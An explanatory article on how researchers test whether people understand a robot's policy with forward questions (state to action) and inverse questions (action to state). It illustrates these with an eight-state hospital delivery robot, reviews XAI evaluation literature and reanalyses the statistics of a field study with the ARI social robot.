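# Testing whether people understand a robot's behaviour with forward and inverse questions

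## Robot policies, explanations and mental models

A robot that works among people can explain its actions in speech, in text or on a screen. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by asking people who have received it questions about the robot, then comparing their answers with the robot's actual behaviour. A forward question describes a situation and asks what the robot will do. An inverse question names something the robot did and asks which situation led to it. Such tests belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people.

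### A delivery robot with eight states

A robot's *state* consists of the facts about the robot and its surroundings on which its choice of action depends. The colour of the corridor walls, for example, is not part of the state if it never affects what the robot does. An *action* is one of the things the robot can do next. The *policy* is the rule that gives the robot's action in each state. It can be written as π: S → A, a mapping from the set of states S to the set of actions A, as in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013), a paper on how robots learn to control their own movements. Engineers may write a policy by hand, or the robot may learn it from experience, in which case there may be no readable statement of it. A tester can work with either kind, as long as someone can run the policy in any given state and see which action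 it gives.

For example, a robot that carries supplies around a hospital might have a state with three yes/no features: whether the battery is low, whether the item on board is urgent, and whether a person is in the path. This gives eight possible states. If the battery is low and the item is not urgent, the robot goes to charge. Otherwise, it waits if a person is in the path and proceeds if nobody is.

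| State | Battery low | Item urgent | Person in path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | wait |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | proceed |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | charge |
| 4 | yes | no | no | charge |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | wait |
| 6 | no | yes | no | proceed |
| 7 | no | no | yes | wait |
| 8 | no | no | no | proceed |

Two states lead to charging, three to waiting and three to proceeding. Some consequences of the policy are easier to see in the table than in the rule. Urgency affects the action only when the battery is low, so swapping an urgent item for a routine one in states 5 to 8 changes nothing. A person in the path affects the action except in states 3 and 4, where the robot leaves for the charger anyway. Most real robots have far too many states to list in a table, so people need explanations instead.

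### An explanation and the simplified rule

An *explanation* is anything the robot presents to a person to convey why it acted as it did or how it chooses. Suppose the robot is carrying clean linen along an empty corridor with a low battery (state 4). It turns round and heads for the charger, and a nurse asks why. The robot answers, "I went to charge because my battery was low."

The answer is true but incomplete. Two conditions had to hold before the robot would charge, a low battery and an item that could wait, and the sentence mentions only the first. Such omissions are normal. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2024), who work on robots that explain themselves, describe good explanations as selected, meaning that they name a few relevant causes and leave out the rest. They also describe explanations as contrastive. A person who asks why the robot did one thing usually wants to know why it did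 that instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. If the nurse is comparing this trip with one this morning, when the robot carried linen past her on a full battery, the low battery is the right cause to name. But if she is comparing it with a trip on which the robot kept carrying blood to an operating theatre despite a low battery, she needs to know that this time the item could wait.

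The sentence is also about a single decision. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision, from global interpretability, knowing the patterns that hold in general. The nurse has received a local explanation but needs a global one for tomorrow, so she makes one herself, concluding that a low battery always means charging.

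This is the *simplified rule*. If she also knows that the robot otherwise waits for people and proceeds when the path is clear, her predictions match the policy in six of the eight states. She is wrong in states 1 and 2, where the battery is low and the item is urgent. She expects the robot to charge, but it waits or proceeds. Her mistake could matter most in these states because somebody is waiting for the item.

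### Mental models

The nurse's *mental model* of the robot is what she now believes about how it works and chooses its actions. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, treats building such a model as the goal of every explanation. It lists two ways to measure the model's accuracy, which are to compare it with the explanation or with the thing explained. The nurse's model fits the explanation well, because she mostly accepted the sentence as stated, but it fits the robot less well. A test that only checked whether she had understood the explanation would miss her error.

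The idea of a mental model is much older than XAI. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) reviewed it after researchers who studied how people steer and supervise machines had used it for at least twenty years, mostly without defining it. Rouse and Morris worried that the term might mean only "knowledge", and they tried to define it by what people use mental models for, which is to describe a system, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Jens Rasmussen, one of the authors they reviewed, had listed purposes in 1979 that included predicting future events and finding the causes of observed ones. Those two purposes correspond closely to the forward and inverse questions, though Rasmussen was writing about people who supervise machinery, not about tests.

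Real people's mental models tend to resemble the nurse's. Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, watched people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on three types of pocket calculator. Only the simplest type needed clearing between problems, yet the users cleared all of them, pressing the button several times to be safe. Norman did not regard this as stupid. One rule that works on every machine saves people from remembering what each one needs, and adds only a few key presses. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and parsimonious, and that people are poor at "running" them, or working through in their heads what a system will do. The nurse's simplified rule is also parsimonious. It drops a condition, is easy to remember, and would seldom fail on a ward with few urgent deliveries.

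Norman also distinguished a person's mental model from the scientist's model of that mental model, and comprehension tests only provide the second. Rouse and Morris similarly warn against inferring too much from a good match between a person's real performance and the performance computed from an assumed mental model. The match makes the assumed model a reasonable approximation for predicting that performance, but it may not be the model the person holds. For example, a nurse who had memorised the table line by line would answer every question about the eight states exactly as a nurse who understood the rule would.

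### From simulatability to comprehension tests

In the mid-2010s many machine-learning researchers claimed that their models were "interpretable" without saying what they meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished several meanings, including *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. The delivery robot easily meets this definition, since anyone who has the rule in front of them can work out its action in a few seconds. Lipton argued that a familiar type of model is not always simulatable, because a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

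Simulatability in this sense is a property of the model and can be established without testing anyone. It also assumes that the person has the model itself, which the nurse does not. She has one sentence about one decision. Lipton classes this as post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a model without showing them how it works. His paper deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not cover robots.

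Doshi-Velez and Kim turned the idea into tasks for people. In what they call human-grounded evaluation, ordinary participants do a simplified version of the real job. In one proposed task, forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and must give the model's output. In another, counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. A *counterfactual question* about the delivery robot would describe state 4, report that the robot went to charge, and ask what change would have made it proceed. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example tasks include no inverse question.

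In forward simulation the correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if that output is wrong. Participants find this hard to keep to. The nurse may feel that a robot with a failing battery ought to charge before it strands a urine sample in a lift, but the question is what the robot will do. The instructions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) warn participants about this. That study uses a large language model instead of a robot, and participants must guess its yes or no answer to a follow-up question even when they think the answer is wrong.

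Researchers have since used both of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tasks. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gave people forward and counterfactual tests and collected more than 2,100 responses. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions of a model's answers made with and without an explanation, and counts the explanation as useful if the predictions improve with it.

Roboticists were working on prediction at the same time. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) presents a way to help users anticipate what a robot will do in situations they have not seen before. The robot explains itself without words, by showing examples of its own behaviour. It picks the examples from which a person could best infer its objective function, the formula that scores how good each outcome is. In a user study on autonomous driving, some ways of choosing the examples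 made people better able to anticipate the car's behaviour in new situations.

### Feeling that one understands

A person can find an explanation excellent and still predict badly. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, therefore proposed measuring several things separately. Researchers who did not build the system should judge the explanation's *goodness*, such as whether it is clear and precise. *Satisfaction* is how well users feel they understand the system. The paper also proposes separate measures of the user's mental model and of performance, meaning how well the person and the machine do the job together.

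For the delivery robot, these measures can give different results. The sentence about the battery is short and clear, so it would probably score well for goodness, and the nurse may be satisfied with it. A test of comprehension would check whether she can say what the robot will do when its battery is low and it is carrying urgent blood. Performance concerns whether the ward gets its blood sooner, which depends on much besides her mental model.

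Hoffman and colleagues expected good explanations to lead to good mental models, and good mental models to good performance, but they presented this as a hypothesis to check. Work they cite from 1984 gave them reason for caution, because people ran a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. Their list of eleven methods for eliciting mental models includes a prediction task, which they recommend as a quick way to learn what a person believes. They advise researchers to collect a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, still separate satisfaction, comprehension and team performance as different levels of evaluation. They study only the first two because their explanations were not meant to improve teamwork.

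*Objective understanding* is understanding shown by correct answers to test questions. *Subjective understanding* is how well people say they understand, usually on a rating scale. Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale measures subjective understanding with items such as "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." *Mirror Eyes* (2025) measures it for a robot head with two versions of its display eyes. After meeting each version, 33 participants filled in a six-item questionnaire on how far they felt able to perceive, understand and predict the system's information processing. The average was 4.9 for one version and 3.42 for the other, a clear difference in how well people felt they could predict the robot, but the questionnaire did not test whether their predictions were correct.

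Studies often measure either subjective or objective understanding, but not both. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. By a count of its overview table, 22 of the papers measured subjective understanding, 25 measured objective understanding, and only nine measured both. Readers of the papers that measured only one cannot check whether the people who felt they understood were the ones who did.

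### One forward and one inverse question

"Forward" and "inverse" are established terms in the study of how people reason about each other. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a forward model predicts what someone will do from assumptions about their beliefs and goals, and an inverse model infers those beliefs and goals from what they did. Questions about robots follow the same pattern, with the state in place of beliefs and goals. In robot control, by contrast, a forward model predicts the effects of a robot's own movements, and an inverse model finds the movements that will produce a desired effect.

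A forward question about the delivery robot might be: *The battery is low, the item on board is urgent, and nobody is in the path. What will the robot do?* This is state 2, in which the robot proceeds. The nurse, who is using the simplified rule, answers that it will charge.

An inverse question might be: *The robot went to charge. Which of the eight states could it have been in?* The correct answer is states 3 and 4. The nurse names states 1 to 4, wrongly including states 1 and 2, in which the robot is carrying an urgent item.

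## Forward questions: from state to action

A forward question gives a person a state *s* and asks for *a* = π(*s*), the robot's action in that state. This assumes that the robot always does the same thing in the same state.

Some robots choose partly at random. Their policy gives each action in a state a probability, written π(*a* | *s*), so a tester can ask for either the most likely action or the probability of each one. Suppose that with a full battery and a clear path the delivery robot proceeds 80% of the time and otherwise pauses. The most likely action is "proceed", but if the tester marked that answer against one recorded trip, someone who knew the policy perfectly would be marked wrong 20% of the time. Asking for probabilities tests more, because someone who thinks the robot always proceeds and someone who knows it sometimes pauses would both name "proceed" as the most likely action.

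Testers also differ in which state they explain. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) define the test with a policy π, a state *s* and an explanation of the policy for that same state, and ask whether people can pick out π(*s*) from a set of possible actions. A person can pass by following the explanation to its conclusion. The nurse's task is harder because she heard an explanation of state 4 and, to answer a question about state 2, must extend it to a case the robot never mentioned. Her answer is therefore better evidence of what she has learned about the policy.

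### Next actions, paths, outcomes and hypothetical changes

Forward questions can look one step ahead or many, and each variant requires different knowledge.

| Variant | Example for the delivery robot | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | The battery is low, the item is urgent and the path is clear. What does the robot do next? | The policy in that state |
| Whole path | From the same start, what does it do at each step until it delivers the item? | The policy in every state along the way, and how each action changes the state |
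| Final outcome | From the same start, does the item arrive before the robot charges? | Enough about the path to tell the possible outcomes apart |
| Action after a hypothetical change | The robot went to charge with a low battery and a routine item. What would it have done if the item had been urgent? | Whether the changed fact matters, given the other facts |

Next-action questions are easy to set and to check. Their drawbacks, according to Gyevnar and Towers, are that people may guess the answer, that some robots have too many possible actions to list, and that one action explains little about a robot that takes hundreds to reach its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, studied the last problem with software agents that had learned to play *Ms. Pac-Man* by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error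 to maximise reward over time. They trained agents for four different goals and asked 100 people which goal an agent was pursuing. People who read a description of the agent's next action were right 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. This suggests that people can know an agent's next action and still have almost no idea what it is trying to achieve, although the study did not use a forward question, because participants had to identify a goal rather than predict an action.

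To answer a path question, a person must predict a whole sequence of actions, each of which produces the state for the next. To trace the delivery robot from state 4, the nurse must know that charging refills the battery, which puts the robot in state 8 if the path stays clear. She must also know that the robot proceeds from state 8. Mistakes accumulate, so someone with a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, has only about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right.

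Path questions need a more forgiving score for this reason. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots and then asked for the robots' paths through layouts they had not seen. One robot was a taxi that lost reward for every action and lost more for driving through mud. Narayan recorded whether each path was optimal and its *regret*, which is the total reward of the optimal path minus that of the participant's path. A path with one wasted step therefore had lower regret than a path through mud.

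Wrong paths can also show what someone believes. In data from an earlier study with the same lessons, Narayan found two different wrong routes through the mud that earned the same total reward. Both made sense if someone thought mud carried a smaller penalty than two ordinary actions. A next-action question would have shown only a wrong turn. The taxi's policy follows from its penalties, so anyone who works them out can plan a path through a new layout. Of the 25 participants who had to explain their answers during the lessons, 15 reasoned mainly about penalties and trade-offs, and they generally predicted better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the task.

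Final-outcome questions test whether people can predict where a robot will end up, without having to predict each step. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), 26 participants taught a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid, then predicted its next action from five states and which goal, if any, it would reach from five states. By the end, people who had watched examples of what the robot had learned got an average of 4.0 of the five actions and 4.8 of the five outcomes right. People who had not watched any got 3.3 and 3.9. (The outcome figures exclude six participants because of a processing error.) Guessing would have given 1.7 correct outcomes out of five, as there were three options. Gu and colleagues point out that several actions may be about equally good in one state, which makes the robot's choice among them hard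 to predict. If two routes lead to the same goal, a person can predict the goal correctly even if they get the next action wrong.

The nurse could be right about an outcome in the same way. Asked whether urgent blood will reach the operating theatre from state 2, she says yes, because she imagines the robot charging first and delivering afterwards. The blood does arrive, but the robot never goes to the charger. Outcome questions may therefore separate good explanations from bad ones less well than questions about what the robot does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes a test in which people watched ten runs of a simulated agent, selected in one of three ways, and predicted whether it would succeed from a new starting point. Accuracy was 63%, 64% and 69% for the three selections. On a task that asked people to pick out the agent's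 behaviour in the new setting, it was 4%, 15% and 36%. The groups had only 10 to 21 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy varied much more between selections on the second task.

A question about a hypothetical change is one form of counterfactual question. It is answered like any other forward question, with π(*s*′), where *s*′ is the state after the change. For example, the robot goes to charge in state 4, but if the item had been urgent, *s*′ would be state 2 and the robot would have proceeded. The same change to state 8 would not change the robot's action, because urgency only matters when the battery is low. The tester also has to make clear what else changes. If a robot estimates people's interest partly from how near they stand, moving someone closer changes both their distance and the robot's estimate of their interest. A participant who doesn't know this may answer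 a different question from the one the tester intended.

### The nurse's answers

The nurse's simplified rule is that the robot always charges when its battery is low. A colleague, who has seen the robot wait and proceed but has never heard it mention its battery, thinks it always waits if somebody is in the path and always proceeds if nobody is.

| State | Robot | Nurse | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
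| 1: battery low, item urgent, person in path | wait | charge (wrong) | wait |
| 2: battery low, item urgent, path clear | proceed | charge (wrong) | proceed |
| 3: battery low, item routine, person in path | charge | charge | wait (wrong) |
| 4: battery low, item routine, path clear | charge | charge | proceed (wrong) |
| 5: battery fine, item urgent, person in path | wait | wait | wait |
| 6: battery fine, item urgent, path clear | proceed | proceed | proceed |
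| 7: battery fine, item routine, person in path | wait | wait | wait |
| 8: battery fine, item routine, path clear | proceed | proceed | proceed |

Both of the nurse's errors come from the missing condition about urgency. Her six correct answers include states 3 and 4, where she is right only because the item happens to be routine.

The colleague also scores six. If the nurse shared his beliefs before the robot spoke to her, its explanation made her answers right in states 3 and 4 but wrong in states 1 and 2. A tester who compared only her totals before and after would conclude that she had learned nothing, when she had learned something true and applied it too widely. The tester would have to look at her answers state by state to see this. If the tester asked about only one of the eight states, chosen at random, the mark alone would be even less useful for working out which rule the nurse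 or the colleague held, because each would have a 75% chance of being right.

### ARI and the imaginary Bob

In *What Would I Do If...?* (2024), Love, Andriella and Alenyà asked people who had come across a robot by chance one forward question each. Their 2026 paper, *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs*, reports that a systematic review of how researchers measure people's understanding of robots found no other evaluation "in the wild".

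The robot was an ARI, a social robot with a tablet. It stood unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days and tried to start conversations with people. Its policy was a set of hand-written rules. For each person *X* that its camera detected, it estimated an engagement value from how far away the person was and whether the two were looking at each other. It multiplied this by its confidence that it had detected the person's pose correctly:

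Score(*X*) = pose confidence(*X*) × engagement(*X*)

If the highest score was above a threshold, the robot looked at the person with that score, waved and said hello. If every score was too low, it greeted nobody in particular, and if it detected no one, it did nothing.

When someone used the tablet, the robot stopped making decisions and showed them a picture of the scene at the time of its last decision, with each person labelled by a letter. The software randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. The control group read only what the robot had decided, for example "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." The second group also read a reason, such as "because they were looking at me". The third group read the decision, the reason and a counterfactual, for example that if Person A had not been looking, the robot would have tried Person B. The robot generated the reasons itself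 by searching a causal model of its decision-making for a fact that, had it been different, would have changed the decision.

Everyone then had to imagine another person in the scene, called Bob. The tablet gave some facts about him, typically that he was two metres away and looking straight at the robot. It then changed one of these facts and asked what the robot would do. For people who had read a reason, it changed the variable in that reason. The options were the correct action, two wrong actions and "I don't know". Love and colleagues scored a correct answer as 1, "I don't know" as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. They asked only one question, without a questionnaire, because the test interrupted people's day. Of the 115 people who took it, they excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once, which left 92.

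To answer reliably, participants had to work out whether Bob's score would beat everyone else's and pass the threshold. A reason such as "because they were looking at me" gives only one factor in the score. It leaves out how gaze combines with distance, and that the robot's confidence in its own camera matters. Like the nurse, these participants had to work out a rule from a true but incomplete explanation of one decision.

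| Condition | Participants | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual statement | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Love and colleagues analysed the scores with what they describe as logistic regression. The overall model was significant (*F*(2, 90) = 3.37, *R*² = 0.07, *p* < 0.05). People who read a reason did better than the control group (β = 0.43, *p* < 0.05), but those who also read a counterfactual statement did not differ significantly from the control group (β = −0.14, *p* = 0.43). A separate regression without the control group found that people who read both did worse than those who read only the reason (*F*(1, 61) = 6.62, *R*² = 0.1, β = −0.57, *p* < 0.05). They conclude that explanations help people predict the robot, and that adding counterfactual statements cancels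 the benefit.

### Do the reported figures agree?

The published means and standard deviations do not support these *p*-values. The group with a reason scored 0.17 higher than the control group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The pooled standard deviation of the two groups is 0.91, so the gap is about 0.19 standard deviations. Its standard error is 0.91 × √(1/30 + 1/31), or about 0.23, so the gap is about 0.7 standard errors. It would need to be about two standard errors to reach *p* < 0.05, and an ordinary *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.47. The gap between the reason and counterfactual groups is 0.20, or about 0.9 standard errors, with a *p*-value of about 0.39. For all three groups together, the means and standard deviations imply an *F* of about 0.43 and an *R*² of about 0.01.

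A misprint in the *F* value alone would not explain this, because the reported *F* and *R*² are consistent with each other. Either the descriptive figures are wrong or the regression used different data or a different coding. Which of these happened is unclear from the paper's description of the model. Logistic regression normally predicts a yes/no outcome, but the scores here have three values, and *F* and *R*² normally come from linear regression. The degrees of freedom are also one too high for a model of 92 people with an intercept. Even if the 0.43 is a log-odds coefficient from a true logistic regression of correct answers against all others, its standard error would be at least 0.5 with groups of this size, so it would not be significant either. Resolving the discrepancy would require the individual answers.

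The number of people who answered correctly can be roughly estimated from the published figures. No whole numbers match every figure exactly, but the closest are 14 of 30 in the control group, 16 of 31 in the group given a reason and 13 of 31 in the group given a counterfactual statement. By this estimate, the group given a reason had about two more correct answers than the control group. Its mean score was also slightly higher, and somewhat more than a third of that difference came from a larger share of people choosing "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer, which scores lower.

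The control group also did better than chance. Picking at random among the three actions would give an average score of −0.33, and the control group's 0.06 is more than two standard errors above that. People who had read no reason could perhaps guess that a sociable robot greets whoever is close and facing it, which would leave less room for a reason to improve their answers.

One question per person is enough to compare group averages, but only with far more people. Each answer received one of three possible scores, usually the highest or lowest, so individual results vary widely. A 95% confidence interval for the benefit of a reason runs from about −0.30 to 0.64, so the published figures are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Detecting a true difference of 0.19 standard deviations with 80% power would take roughly 450 people in each group. The questions also varied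 in difficulty, since each came from a real scene. Those about distance averaged 0.37, while those about the other three variables averaged between −0.03 and −0.05. This difference is about twice as large as any between the conditions, and random assignment can easily give groups of 30 an uneven share of the easy questions.

One question also can't show whether a particular person understood. A participant who guesses among the three actions will be right a third of the time, and one with the wrong rule may be right more often. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares explanations of a non-robotic AI, has a session of 40 forward questions per person. People on their way to a lecture are unlikely to answer 40 questions from a robot, but even four or five would have made it possible to check whether each person was consistently right.

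### Why the counterfactual statement might not have helped

Love and colleagues offer two possible explanations but acknowledge that their data cannot establish either. One is that the extra sentence increased people's cognitive load and confused them. Love's project poster, *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*, gives this as its hypothesis and lists the question as future work.

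The other possible explanation is that the statement reinforced a false impression of what the robot wanted. In one example, the robot had approached Person A, and would have approached Person C if C had been very interested in it. Some readers may think the robot would have preferred to talk to C and settled for A. The policy contains only scores, with no such preference, and a reader who thinks the robot prefers a particular person may misjudge what it would do about Bob.

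A simpler possibility is that the statement was about the wrong people. Someone told that the robot would have turned to Person B if Person A had looked away learns something about how A and B rank, but not where Bob would rank.

All three accounts explain a drop that may not have happened. On the published averages, the group given the counterfactual statement scored less than one standard error below the group given only the reason. If a larger study did find a drop, adding a group that read an equally long explanation without a counterfactual would show whether the length or the content caused it.

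## Inverse questions: from action to state

An inverse question gives a person an action *a* and asks which state led to it. People who work near a robot face this problem. A nurse can see that a delivery robot has stopped at the end of a corridor, but she can't see its battery level and may not know what it is carrying. To judge whether it will start moving again by itself, she has to work out why it stopped.

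If the policy always gives the same action in the same state, the states that lead to *a* form a set:

S(*a*) = {*s* ∈ S : π(*s*) = *a*}

The set contains every state *s* in which the policy gives the action *a*. Mathematicians call it the preimage of *a*. For the delivery robot, S(charge) contains states 3 and 4, S(wait) contains states 1, 5 and 7, and S(proceed) contains states 2, 6 and 8.

### Several states behind one action

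A forward question has one correct answer because the policy gives exactly one action in each state. If a robot has more states than actions, however, some states must share an action. With eight states and three actions, for example, at least three states must share one. If several states share the action of waiting, the inverse question "The robot is waiting. Which state is it in?" has no single answer, even for the engineer who wrote the policy.

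The problem is worse for robots that measure things on a continuous scale. Suppose the ARI robot in the study by Love and colleagues had a threshold of 0.3. A person who was very interested in the robot (engagement 0.9) but whom the camera saw badly (confidence 0.3) would score 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is below the threshold. A person whom the camera saw clearly (0.9) but who showed little interest (0.3) would get the same score. In both cases, and in infinitely many others, the robot would greet nobody in particular. A bystander might attribute the vague greeting to a lack of interest when the cause was a poor camera view.

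The nurse and her colleague give these answers if someone asks them for every state that could lead to each action:

| Action | Correct states | Nurse | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| Wait | 1, 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Proceed | 2, 6, 8 | 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Each column places all eight states under an action, so it holds the same information as eight forward answers. If people applied their beliefs perfectly in both directions, a tester who had asked all the forward questions would learn nothing from the inverse ones. But people are poor at running their mental models, as Norman found with his calculator users, and the two kinds of question require different work. Answering the forward question about state 2 takes one run of the rule, while finding every state that leads to waiting requires either running the rule eight times or rearranging it.

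Some actions are easier to trace back to their states than others. The delivery robot's rule begins with the condition for charging, so a person who remembers the rule can answer the question about charging by repeating that condition. In the next part of the rule, the robot *otherwise* waits if somebody is in the path. To answer the question about waiting, the person must remember that "otherwise" excludes the states in which the robot charges, and so leave out state 3.

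An inverse question can also teach the person being tested, because it reveals an action the robot took. The colleague's rule never predicts that the robot will go to charge, so when the tester says that it did, the colleague learns that his rule is wrong before he answers. A forward question about state 4 would have let him answer "proceed" without learning this. Asking the inverse question early may therefore change the colleague's later answers.

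### Asking for every state

When several states are correct, the most direct approach is to ask for all of them, which turns a question about one event into a question about the policy. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of work on robots, similarly distinguishes local questions, about specific decisions at a given time, from global ones, about how the robot decides in general. "Which state was the robot in this morning when it went to charge?" is a local question, and answering it requires a record of that morning. The global version, "In which states does the robot go to charge?", can be answered from the policy.

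Participants can tick states on a one-page list of eight, but ten yes/no features would give 1,024 states, and participants would have to describe the set instead. "The battery is low and the item can wait" describes S(charge) exactly. The nurse would write "the battery is low", which includes two states too many. The tester can read a person's rule almost directly from a description, but has to interpret the wording. For example, "when it's nearly flat and not busy" may or may not mean the same two conditions.

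One mistaken belief usually makes more than one of these answers wrong. The nurse adds states 1 and 2 to the set for charging, so she leaves state 1 out of the set for waiting and state 2 out of the set for proceeding. A single missing condition makes all three sets wrong, although she still places six of the eight states correctly. Her mark therefore depends on how the answers are scored.

The method works less well for a robot that acts partly at random, because the set must then include every state in which the robot has any chance of taking the action, which may be nearly all states. The set also doesn't distinguish states that almost always lead to the action from states that rarely do.

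### Offering options of which only one fits

A multiple-choice question can have a single correct answer even when several states lead to the same action, as long as only one of those states is among the options. How much the question tests then depends on the wrong options, or distractors.

Suppose the question is: *The robot went to charge. Which of these states was it in?* The options are state 4 (battery low, item routine, path clear) and states 6, 7 and 8. The nurse's simplified rule leads her to choose state 4, the only option with a low battery, and she is right. Her rule leaves out the condition about urgency, but that doesn't affect her answer here.

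Now the tester replaces state 8 with state 2, in which the battery is low, the item is urgent and the path is clear:

| Option | Robot's action | Action under the nurse's rule |
|---|---|---|
| State 4: battery low, item routine, path clear | charge | charge |
| State 2: battery low, item urgent, path clear | proceed | charge |
| State 6: battery fine, item urgent, path clear | proceed | proceed |
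| State 7: battery fine, item routine, person in path | wait | wait |

Two options now fit her rule, so she can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Someone who knows the policy still has only one possible answer.

Distractors chosen at random would often fail to reveal her error. Six states do not lead to charging, so there are 20 ways to choose three of them. In four of these, all three distractors have a full battery and she is certain to be right. In 12 she must guess between two options, and in the remaining four among three. On average she would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

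An explanation can also give the answer away. In ordinary forward tests, researchers hide the action. For example, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withheld the AI's classification so that participants had to infer it instead of reading it off. For an inverse question, the tester must hide the state, but an explanation of the same decision usually reveals part of it. Someone who has just read "I went to charge because my battery was low" can pick the only option with a low battery without knowing anything else about the robot. Adding state 2 to the options prevents this leakage, because two options then have a low battery.

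Even when the options are well chosen, participants can answer without reasoning backwards. They can work out what the robot would do in each state and stop at the one that gives the right action. A question with four options then becomes up to four forward questions. This is a legitimate way to answer, but the score is then weak evidence of whether the person could have thought of the state unprompted, as the nurse must when she finds a robot standing still.

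The options also have to be believable. If a robot always unloads before it docks, a participant can rule out the distractor "on the charger with an item on board" from knowledge of the building alone. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* makes the same point about counterfactual explanations in robotics, which are of little use unless the imagined state and action are both physically possible.

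### Asking for the likeliest state

The tester can instead keep every possible state as an option and ask which is most probable. Bayes' rule gives the answer by converting the probability of the action in each state into the probability of each state given the action.

Let P(*s*) be the probability that the robot is in state *s* before anyone sees what it does. The probability that it is in state *s* and takes action *a* is π(*a* | *s*) P(*s*). The same quantity is also P(*s* | *a*) P(*a*), the probability of the action multiplied by the probability of the state given that action. Setting the two equal and dividing by P(*a*) gives

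P(*s* | *a*) = π(*a* | *s*) P(*s*) / P(*a*)

P(*a*) is the total probability of the action over all states. It is the same whichever state is under consideration, so it does not affect their ranking, and the rule shortens to

P(*s* | *a*) ∝ π(*a* | *s*) P(*s*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The delivery robot always does the same thing in the same state, so π(*a* | *s*) is either 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then simply removes the states that do not lead to the action and scales up the rest until they add to 100%.

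For example, suppose the battery is low with probability 0.2, the item is urgent with probability 0.3, and a person is in the path with probability 0.4, all independently. The robot is waiting.

| State | Calculation of P(*s*) | P(*s*) | P(*s* given "wait") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: battery low, item urgent, person in path | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.024 | 7% |
| 7: battery fine, item routine, person in path | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.224 | 65% |
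| 5: battery fine, item urgent, person in path | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.096 | 28% |

The three probabilities add up to 0.344, which is P(wait). Dividing each by 0.344 gives the last column, where state 7 is the most likely.

To answer an inverse question, a person needs to know how common each state is as well as how the robot chooses. Suppose a nurse in the operating theatres knows the policy perfectly. Most of what she sees the robot carry is urgent, so she puts the probability of an urgent item at 0.7. By her figures, state 5 has a probability of about 60% and state 7 about 26%, so she answers "state 5". The tester marks her wrong, but her only error is about how common urgent deliveries are across the hospital.

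The ward nurse, by contrast, holds the simplified rule but answers all three inverse questions correctly if she knows the true frequencies. For each action, she picks the most common of the states she considers. She chooses state 7 over state 5 for "wait", state 8 over state 6 for "proceed", and state 4 from states 1 to 4 for "charge". Her mistakes concern states 1 and 2, which are too rare to be the most likely explanation of anything the robot does.

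A tester can avoid the first nurse's problem by stating the frequencies, but the participant then has more arithmetic to do. Asking for probabilities instead of the single most likely state would reveal the ward nurse's error. Told that the robot went to charge, she would put the chance that it was carrying an urgent item at 30%, when the true chance is zero.

Busy periods may bring both urgent deliveries and crowded corridors. If so, the features are not independent, and state 5 is more common than the table implies. The policy also affects how often each state occurs, since a robot that goes to charge promptly spends little time with a low battery. A tester who changes the policy between two parts of a study may therefore have to measure the state frequencies again.

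Bayes' rule also works for robots that act partly at random. Suppose again that the delivery robot pauses 20% of the time when it has a full battery and a clear path, and that a pause looks the same as waiting. The robot is now stationary with probability 0.2 in each of states 6 and 8. State 7 is still the most likely explanation, but its probability falls from 65% to about 51%, and there is a 22% chance that nobody is in the way.

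### Reasoning from cause to effect and back

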